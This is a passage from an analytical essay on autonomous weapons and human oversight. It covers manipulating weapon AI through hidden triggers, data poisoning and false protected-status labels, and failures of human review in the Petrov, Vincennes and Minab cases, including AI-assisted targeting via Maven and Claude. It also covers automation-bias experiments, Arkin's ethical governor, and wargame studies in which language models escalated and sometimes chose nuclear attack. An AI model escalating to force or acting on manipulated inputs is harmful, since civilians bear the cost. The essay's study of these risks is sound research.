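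Under these rules, the people who handed out the bags would be attackers, because they directed the gun at a category of victim. The harder case is a defender who wants a weapon to waste its shots and does not care what it hits. Kwik argues that this defender should also have an attacker's duties if deaths, injuries or damage are foreseeable. Even a careful user often cannot detect the manipulation before the weapon fires, so if only the user had to consider the civilians nearby, nobody who knew about the danger would have to weigh it.

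On this view, hidden triggers will often count as attacks because the opponent chooses when to use them. Ordinary poisoning is less likely to count because the opponent cannot know where or when the weapon will operate. Hiding soldiers from a weapon raises fewer problems because it makes the weapon less violent.

Hiding soldiers from an autonomous weapon is more controversial if the manipulation makes the software label them as Red Cross staff. The law prohibits perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy after falsely claiming protected status. Kwik prefers to read this as requiring the deception of a human being, so deceiving only software would not count. That reading fits the wording of a treaty written for people, but it could weaken the protection of real medics, because an army whose weapons had often spared mislabelled soldiers would be tempted to program the weapons to ignore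 the label.

Kwik argues that even if the opponent is held responsible, the weapon's user must still monitor the weapon and make it resistant to manipulation, at least where the manipulation is foreseeable and identifiable. Gaeta holds that a strike remains the act of the state whose forces used the weapon, even if nobody intended the strike. On that view, it would be even harder for the state to blame the deceiver.

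Kwik's test would be difficult to apply after a strike because it depends on what the opponent knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technical evidence, since a precisely timed trigger is unlikely to have produced its result by accident. But most of that evidence would be in the records of the army that owned the weapon, and that army would have an interest in blaming its enemy.

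## What human deliberation adds and how it fails

Critics of autonomous weapons usually want a person to check each target before a strike. The protection this gives depends on how well people do the job with the time, information and workload they actually have. Their record includes one famous success and several disasters, and it is the standard for judging a machine.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

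Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites monitored American launch sites for the heat of missile engines. The system reported one missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to choose a response. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

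Petrov had reasons that the system did not take into account. He had learned that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the system, which was new and, he thought, had gone into service too early. Soviet ground radars showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

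Petrov's reasoning resembles Bayes' rule with sensible starting probabilities. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, and the new system gave a false warning on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, a warning would be about 100 times more likely to be false than true. These numbers are invented, but Petrov could roughly compare the real probabilities because he knew something about both nuclear strategy and the system's faults.

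Petrov's single success, which people often cite as proof that a human belongs in the loop, is weak evidence of how other officers would act. Even if only one officer in five would have made the same choice, there was a 20% chance that one of them would be on duty that night. Petrov later said that he had never been sure, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. He had no authority to launch weapons, so nobody knows whether a wrong report from him would have led to war.

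The same armed forces had made a terrible mistake less than four weeks earlier. On 1 September, a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers had tracked the airliner on and off for more than two hours.

### The crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the radar on the American warship Vincennes correctly tracked Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed along a commercial route towards Dubai. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew of the Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, came to believe that it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles at it.

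Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, but US Navy investigators found from the ship's recordings that it was climbing. Crew members also reported a military identification code, although the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian one. The investigators thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner departed, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it.

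The investigators blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment". Once someone said "F-14", the crew fitted later information to that idea. The equipment may have made this easier. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings themselves. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American jet. Some later analysts think that someone asked about the old number and got the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's.

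David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, watched the same airliner on his own radar and decided it was not a threat. His ship was not in the gun battle. A person was in the loop on both ships, so the two captains must have reached different conclusions for some other reason, such as workload, expectations or character.

### Evidence that all points the same way

Troops under fire can also attack the wrong target when nobody misreads a display. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire,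 and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos does not explain why the reports were all wrong at once. They may have been less independent than they seemed. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see movement as hostile, so the intercepts may have influenced both later reports.

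He concludes from the incident that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but that a machine should not make the decision in close ground combat because it cannot judge intent and context as a person does. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean. His mistake supports the case for such software better than the case against letting machines decide, since it shows human judgment failing in the conditions where he considers it essential. But he also describes telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a weapon could not have done.

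### The school in Minab

A strike planned in offices, away from the exhaustion and danger the Rangers faced, can also go wrong. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and could not share everything they knew. They said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds.

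Counts of the dead differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), from late November, lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives 156 as a minimum, based on reporting by Drop Site News. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian officials spoke of at least 175 dead in early March, but the authorities' final toll is 168, according to the Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims*. In all these counts, most of the dead were children.

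The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and an American database still listed it as part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school had been fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

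At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the database from which the US military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting on that database, called MIDB. It dates from the 1980s, people still enter much of its data by hand, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, using images that were reportedly seven years old.

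The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the old classification to Central Command, which ran the war, and officers there used it to set the missiles' coordinates. They were supposed to check older data against recent images. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally have looked at such a target again in the last day or two before the attack. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did, and reviewers who saw only the existing file had little reason to ask.

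Two other checks were optional. One was target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but whether Central Command did the vetting is unknown. The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, which had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. The officials told Bloomberg that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site, but they could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

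### What Maven does

Most of the argument about AI in the Minab strike concerns the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Central Command said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

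Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data from the same year put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since, so these figures may not describe the version in use in 2026. They also measure a different task from the one that failed in Minab, where seeing the building was not the problem.

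By 2026, as well as recognising objects, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested munitions and directions of attack. Preparing a list of proposed targets once took staff hours, but officials told Bloomberg that much of this work now took several minutes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

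Accounts differ about what Anthropic's language model Claude contributed inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since "suggesting" could mean finding new targets or ranking and summarising ones that people had listed years before.

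### What investigators have established about AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error came from a common kind of human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since software can quickly compare satellite images or search the internet.

In September, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a less favourable account. They said the school's uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They also said some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence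 its software was at fault.

These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false entry and failed to correct it for years. Automation bias may then have made the last reviewers less likely to look for the mistake, if they assumed the software had already checked for it. No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school independently of the old entry, or that anyone in the approval chain saw a warning and ignored it.

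Critics put more weight on speed. Officials in the inquiry said that the order for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. This is better evidence than the War on the Rocks figure of about 86 seconds per decision, which comes from dividing a day by the more than 1,000 targets American forces hit in the first 24 hours. The figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people work in parallel and most fixed targets were on lists long before the war.

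The haste was also probably unnecessary. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, points out in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack, especially when a country chooses when to start the war. A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile at once, but the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a building and could probably have taken more time.

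More time alone would not have been enough. The military had almost seven years after the analyst's note to correct the entry, and another hour spent rereading the same file would have changed nothing. But an hour would have been long enough to look at a recent satellite image. Software might have done this too. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for signs that a target is not legitimate, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the main fault was the lack of a mandatory fresh check in a process that software had made faster but no safer.

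The Pentagon's conclusions could change this assessment, but it had not published them as of late November, according to ABC Color. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the US midterm elections. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

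*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published since then, looked at Maven's earlier use by examining American strikes in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI into targeting, and it found no evidence that the technology reduced that harm. This counts against claims that such software had already made war safer for civilians. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, around the time the project began.

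### Twenty seconds per target

The most specific claim about hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

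According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate, and then allowed staff to use its lists without examining the underlying data for each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the militant groups had no women among their fighters.

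The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers' accounts agree on the main points, but nobody outside the military has published records showing how long reviews took. The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's testimony about a particular period, and other reviewers may have taken longer.

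If the testimony is accurate, the review could correct very few errors. A 90% accuracy rate among 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 wrong ones. Confirming that each person is male would remove any women wrongly listed, but not male civilians. An extra ten minutes would have achieved little if the reviewer had spent them on the same check.

### Experiments on automation bias

It is rarely clear from a real strike whether a reviewer agreed with a machine because it was right or simply deferred to it. Experiments can distinguish the two because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong.

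*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid failed to give an alert, students who had it noticed 59% of the problems, while students with only the gauges noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The gauges showed the correct information in both situations.

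*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) examined the question in a setting closer to war, through two experiments with more than 500 people in total. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, to encourage them to take the task seriously. Each participant then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

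The robot's opinions were random, and the participants knew it could be wrong, but they still changed their answers in most of the cases where it disagreed. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but accuracy fell to around 50% after the robot's advice. The reversals explain the drop, because someone who is right 70% of the time and reverses 60% of answers when contradicted will be right in 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%, of the cases where the robot disagrees. Making the robot look or behave more like a person had little effect.

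The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a command post. Participants saw each picture only briefly and could not look again, so it was reasonable to give some weight to a second opinion. They were also not trained officers, and no lives were at stake. But a reviewer who has a few seconds to judge a symbol on a map also has only a weak impression of their own and a confident suggestion from software.

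*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), a much larger study, found that deference depends on who is deferring. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its picture. After their first answer, some received a recommendation that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, with varying descriptions of how thoroughly that source had been tested or trained. They could then change their answer.

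People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and less self-confidence also affected how readily people switched. Brief training may not fix the problem, since a short course could move soldiers from the first group into the second. But the respondents were members of the public, and reading a survey question is very different from working with one system for months.

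Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias either. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of research, much of it from aviation, and found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice and instructions did not prevent it. People monitored automation worst when they had several other tasks at the same time, which is normal in a wartime headquarters.

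### When a reviewer can change the outcome

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the source under review. Petrov's reason for doubting the satellite warning did not depend on the satellites. In Minab, a recent photograph or an internet search would have provided such information, but the final reviewers apparently had neither. If the only evidence is a file that wrongly describes a school as a naval building, even a conscientious reviewer has almost no chance of catching the error.

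Time helps only if people use it to get such information or consider another explanation. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car by drone for about eight hours because they thought the driver was planning a bombing. He worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed ten civilians, including him and seven children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. Watching for eight hours gave the team more observations to misinterpret. Someone assigned to argue that the driver was innocent might have made better use of that time.

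Workload determines how much time each case gets. Suppose that properly checking a planned target takes 20 minutes, an invented figure that is probably too low for a difficult case. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. Central Command's civilian-harm team had only one specialist left, who could check 24 targets in a shift at that rate. A military that uses software to produce target lists faster therefore has to add reviewers, start earlier or attack fewer targets to keep the same standard of review.

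A reviewer must also be able to stop the strike. The analyst who noticed the changes in Minab in 2019 had the right information but no effective way to remove the site from the list. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A CIA officer had doubted the location and told colleagues beforehand, but the attack went ahead. Procedure can also weaken the power to refuse. If an officer has to justify each refusal in writing but not each approval, a tired officer will approve more.

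That authority matters for more than catching factual errors, because a correctly identified and lawful target may still be the wrong one to hit. A War on the Rocks article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He has been correctly identified and a strike would be lawful, but killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A human can weigh this only if told about the talks. The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which software filters the options shown to the commander approving strikes. That commander could refuse any strike on the list but would never learn about a better alternative that had been left off.

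Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army could test its own approval procedures by adding known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, to target lists in training exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject at wartime speed. Airport security software tests screeners in a similar way, by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the army's reviewers approved 18 errors out of 20, their approval would offer civilians very little protection. Repeating the exercise with a machine as the reviewer would allow a direct comparison.

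## How deliberation might be built into a weapon

Such a comparison needs a machine with a procedure for deciding not to strike. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several. One checks every attack against written rules, another weighs the harm of a wrongful strike against the harm of sparing a real threat, and others store decisions that people made before launch. Researchers have also put language models in command of simulated countries to see how they decide.

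### The ethical governor

The ethical governor is a prototype that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in the late 2000s with US Army funding. They named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and either allows the attack or blocks it.

The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor reports, and map and mission data. It turns these into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". If the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty, the governor checks the statements against two sets of rules. The prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and the mission's orders, and any one that applies blocks the attack. The obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys,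 come from the orders alone, and at least one must apply before the weapon may fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that legal permission alone is not enough, because they want every attack to follow from an order that a person has accepted.

If an attack passes both checks, the software estimates its collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon on board, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. It then compares this harm with the target's importance, which planners rate from 1 to 5. At level 1 the governor allows no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allows even damage that it classes as high. If the harm is too great, the software tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

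This search may not find the least harmful attack, because it stops at the first acceptable weapon. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). A missile is 20% effective but endangers civilians only within 20 feet. The governor evaluates the missile only if the bomb would do too much harm from every release point.

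The philosopher Zając (2023) objects that a table of levels does not remove the vagueness of "excessive" harm, because officers would have to argue about what counts as "low" or "medium" damage instead.

### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation. They based one scenario on the US military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulated version, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its permitted zone. The control software proposes an attack, as the researchers had programmed it to do for every enemy it identified. The governor lists the relevant facts: the aircraft has identified the target, which is inside the zone and near a cultural landmark. Being near the landmark triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

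In another scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The orders require an attack and no prohibition rules it out. The governor rejects release points from which the bomb would damage either building, and finds one from which it would damage neither. It approves the attack from there, although the blast might kill the people in the taxi.

The prototype received these facts as input and did not have to perceive them. The researchers supplied a map with the cemetery, the hospital and the permitted zones, and made up the weapons' effects and the limits on damage. The simulation identified the people in the cemetery as enemy fighters. Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would one day identify targets accurately. The scenarios therefore show that software can apply such rules to correct facts. If the governor had received the American database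 entry for the school in Minab, it would have treated the school as part of a naval base.

Turning the law into rules is also difficult. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons, reported that attempts to put rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed because of the complexity, and that no practical method could imitate the qualitative judgments that proportionality requires. The governor's table does not imitate those judgments either, since people have to make them when they fill it in.

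Arkin describes several related systems built by other researchers in his chapter of a volume from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017). The US Naval Postgraduate School checks an undersea vehicle's mission for violations before they occur, such as entering a forbidden area. British researchers use formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to ensure that an aircraft's software picks the most ethical plan available under its rules. A team in Bristol built a robot that predicts the consequences of its options before acting. Arkin considered all this work basic research and thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away".

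### The responsibility advisor

If a governor applies a bad rule correctly, someone still has to answer for the result. Arkin's team therefore designed a second program, the responsibility advisor, which takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military number and the date of their last training, and the program checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
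3. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one by one.
4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor also controls overrides. One operator can stop an attack at once, but it takes two people to authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, and the program would report their decision to legal authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser not to allow overrides of the governor's blocks.

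The override has a flaw if engineers build it literally, because it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop the weapon. A bus then drives up and the governor withdraws permission. The override now reverses a refusal, so the weapon may fire unless the two-person rule prevents it. A stop command that always takes priority would avoid the problem.

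An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. In the cemetery scenario, it listed both the mission's requirement to attack such fighters and the legal ban on attacks near cultural property. The test showed that the program could present the rules, but not that real operators would read them or decide differently. A tired operator could click past them, as people often do with software licences. The researchers were still studying the advisor's effect on decisions when they described it.

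### When a weapon should hold fire

The governor refuses to attack when its certainty about a target is too low, but its designers left planners to set that level for each mission. They could use the cost-based rule for setting a classifier's threshold, with a separate figure for each kind of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the target is genuine, *B* the harm from sparing a real threat and *C* the harm of a wrongful strike. Striking has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C* and holding fire an expected harm of *pB*, so the weapon should strike only if:

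*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

As before, the threshold is 0.9 if *C* is nine times *B*. Below that, the weapon abstains, either by not acting or by referring the case to a person. The rule does not account for harm to civilians near a genuine target, so that needs a separate check.

The rule works only if the weapon uses the right value of *p*. Suppose its classifier gives an object a score of 0.97, but only 70% of objects with that score are genuine. The table shows the expected harm of each choice, with *B* set to 1 and *C* to 9.

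| Actual chance that the target is genuine | Harm expected from striking | Harm expected from holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 2.70 | 0.70 |

A weapon that treated the score as accurate would strike, although striking is nearly four times as harmful as holding fire. In 100 such cases, it would attack about 30 wrong targets, compared with the three expected from its scores.

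Recalibrating the scores on past cases can correct this, but only while new cases resemble the old ones. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a ground robot whose software reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence. In normal light, and with objects like those in the training data, a commander may be right to rely on that score. But the score could also be 95% in fog, when the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck, or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

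A higher threshold would not solve this problem if the fog caused wrong objects to score 0.99. The weapon also needs a way to detect changed conditions, such as a visibility sensor or a test of how closely the image resembles its training data. Devitt warns that it may be very hard to build a system that can detect when its own readings are unreliable.

### Waiting for more evidence

Besides striking or holding fire, a weapon can often look again. Suppose *p* is really 0.7 and *B* and *C* are still 1 and 9. If the weapon has to decide at once, it should hold fire, at an expected harm of 0.7. But suppose it can circle and use a second sensor, which correctly classifies both genuine and false targets 95% of the time.

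If the second sensor indicates a genuine target, Bayes' rule raises *p* from 0.7 to about 0.98, and the weapon should strike. If it indicates a false one, *p* falls to about 0.11, and the weapon should hold fire. Overall, the chance of a wrongful strike is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and the chance of sparing a real threat is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. The expected harm is 0.015 × 9 + 0.035 × 1, or 0.17, compared with 0.7 for deciding at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.53 in expected harm, for example from a real launcher firing or driving away in the meantime.

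Checking a target with a second sensor helps only if the two sensors make different mistakes. There is no time to wait for a second reading when a missile is seconds from impact, but a weapon should usually be able to wait before striking a parked vehicle.

A weapon must also be able to abstain safely. A loitering munition that does not attack still has a warhead and limited fuel, so it must be able to land, disarm itself or crash somewhere empty. If it refers the case to a person instead, it needs a working radio link and someone with time to review the case.

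### Decisions made before launch

All these procedures require the weapon to make judgments during its mission. People could instead do more of the judging beforehand, when they have time to consult experts. Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system. This is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

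A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would first run the system through many scenarios. They would slow down fast scenarios, such as a reply to a cyber attack, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as weeks of undersea surveillance, to keep people's attention. The team would then write a directive stating which missions the commander authorises, in what terrain and weather, and which actions the system may take under which conditions. The directive would also state who is responsible for what and which records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and follow the instructions for the closest match.

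Devitt wants planners to consider inaction too. For example, an autonomous vessel on a secret mission might come across people in a stranded boat. The directive would have to specify whether the vessel should help them and reveal its position.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is much evidence that they have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed, and few conversations cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they understand well, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

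That second point could make the problem worse. A medical directive guides a relative or doctor, who can notice that the situation is not what the patient had in mind. A weapon out of contact has no one to notice this for it. It needs a way to measure how well the closest scenario in its directive matches the situation, and an instruction not to strike if the match is poor.

Simpler limits on area, time and target type avoid some of this difficulty because the weapon only has to check its position, its clock and a short list of targets. But they still depend on the planners' information about the area staying accurate. Suppose a zone has no civilians in it when planners choose it, and there is a 1% chance each hour that some will enter. The chance that someone has entered is about 4% after four hours and 21% after a day. A time limit therefore protects civilians even if the rest of the plan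 stays the same. An opponent who can feed the weapon false position data can defeat an area limit, but not a timer that runs on the weapon's own clock.

### Dividing the proportionality test

Area limits cannot protect civilians who are beside a lawful target. Zając proposes that people and software share the proportionality test, which he divides into estimating collateral damage, assessing the military advantage of the strike, and judging whether the damage would be excessive. He thinks software can estimate the damage, because predicting the effects of an explosion is mostly physics and armies already use software to help with it. He leaves the other two parts to people, because both require an understanding of war and society that he does not expect machines to have in the foreseeable future.

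For a strike on a particular target, such as a railway bridge, a commander would decide beforehand how much civilian harm would be excessive. The weapon would fly there, estimate the harm and strike only if the estimate was below that limit. Zając notes that crewed aircraft already carry out attacks under limits set by senior officers. He adds that pilots might underestimate the harm because they want the mission to succeed, a motive that software lacks.

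Zając suggests that commanders set "price tags" for targets that a weapon finds by itself. Every few days, they would decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying, say, a tank in one sector of the front. The weapon could not detect that a particular tank was blocking a vital road, so it would use only the general value of destroying a tank. It should therefore strike in fewer cases than a soldier who knew about the road.

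Critics have objected to setting such values in advance. The legal scholar Markus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that people can often judge this a few hours ahead, and that artillery and torpedoes also involve a delay between decision and impact. He accepts that the judgment can go out of date. A railway link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building may stop being important to the enemy's defence within an hour.

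The lawyer Daniele Amoroso objects that a price tag reduces a moral judgment to arithmetic. Zając answers that reasonable people can agree on broad limits even when they cannot agree on an exact number. Most would think it excessive to kill 100 civilians to destroy one tank, but would accept killing one civilian in most circumstances. He compares price tags to the rules doctors use to ration treatment in an emergency.

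These replies are reasonable, but they understate how hard the software's share of the work is. Software can use physics to predict how far a blast will reach, but not how many people are inside the building next door. Software with the drone video from the 2021 Kabul strike could have predicted the blast accurately and still undercounted the victims.

A limit for each strike also does not cap total civilian deaths. If 200 weapons each have a limit of one expected civilian death, together they could kill about 200 civilians without any weapon exceeding its limit. A limit on expected deaths can allow strikes that risk a rare disaster, too. A 2% chance of killing 40 people in a shelter is 0.8 expected deaths, which is below the limit. Commanders could address both problems by adding a limit for the whole operation and another for the worst plausible outcome.

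Zając also notes that destroying a tank can have little or no value, such as when its crew has abandoned it or the enemy is about to surrender. He treats such strikes as errors that commanders must allow for, as they do with soldiers, and says that only empirical tests can show whether a weapon is reliable enough.

### Language models in simulated wars

Fixed rules and values assigned to outcomes in advance cannot cover a situation that nobody foresaw. A language model can at least respond to one, because it can read a description of almost any situation and produce arguments for and against an attack. Several experiments have tested how such models behave when they can choose force, but they tested decisions made by governments rather than decisions about single strikes.

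*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now outdated. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every copy wrote its private reasoning and then picked from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model, for 150 simulations in all.

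All the models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a simulation. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7% of its actions and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

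The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that training strongly affects how readily a model chooses force, so one model's behavior is a poor predictor of another's. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also describes an earlier study in which decisions varied substantially with the model and the country it represented.

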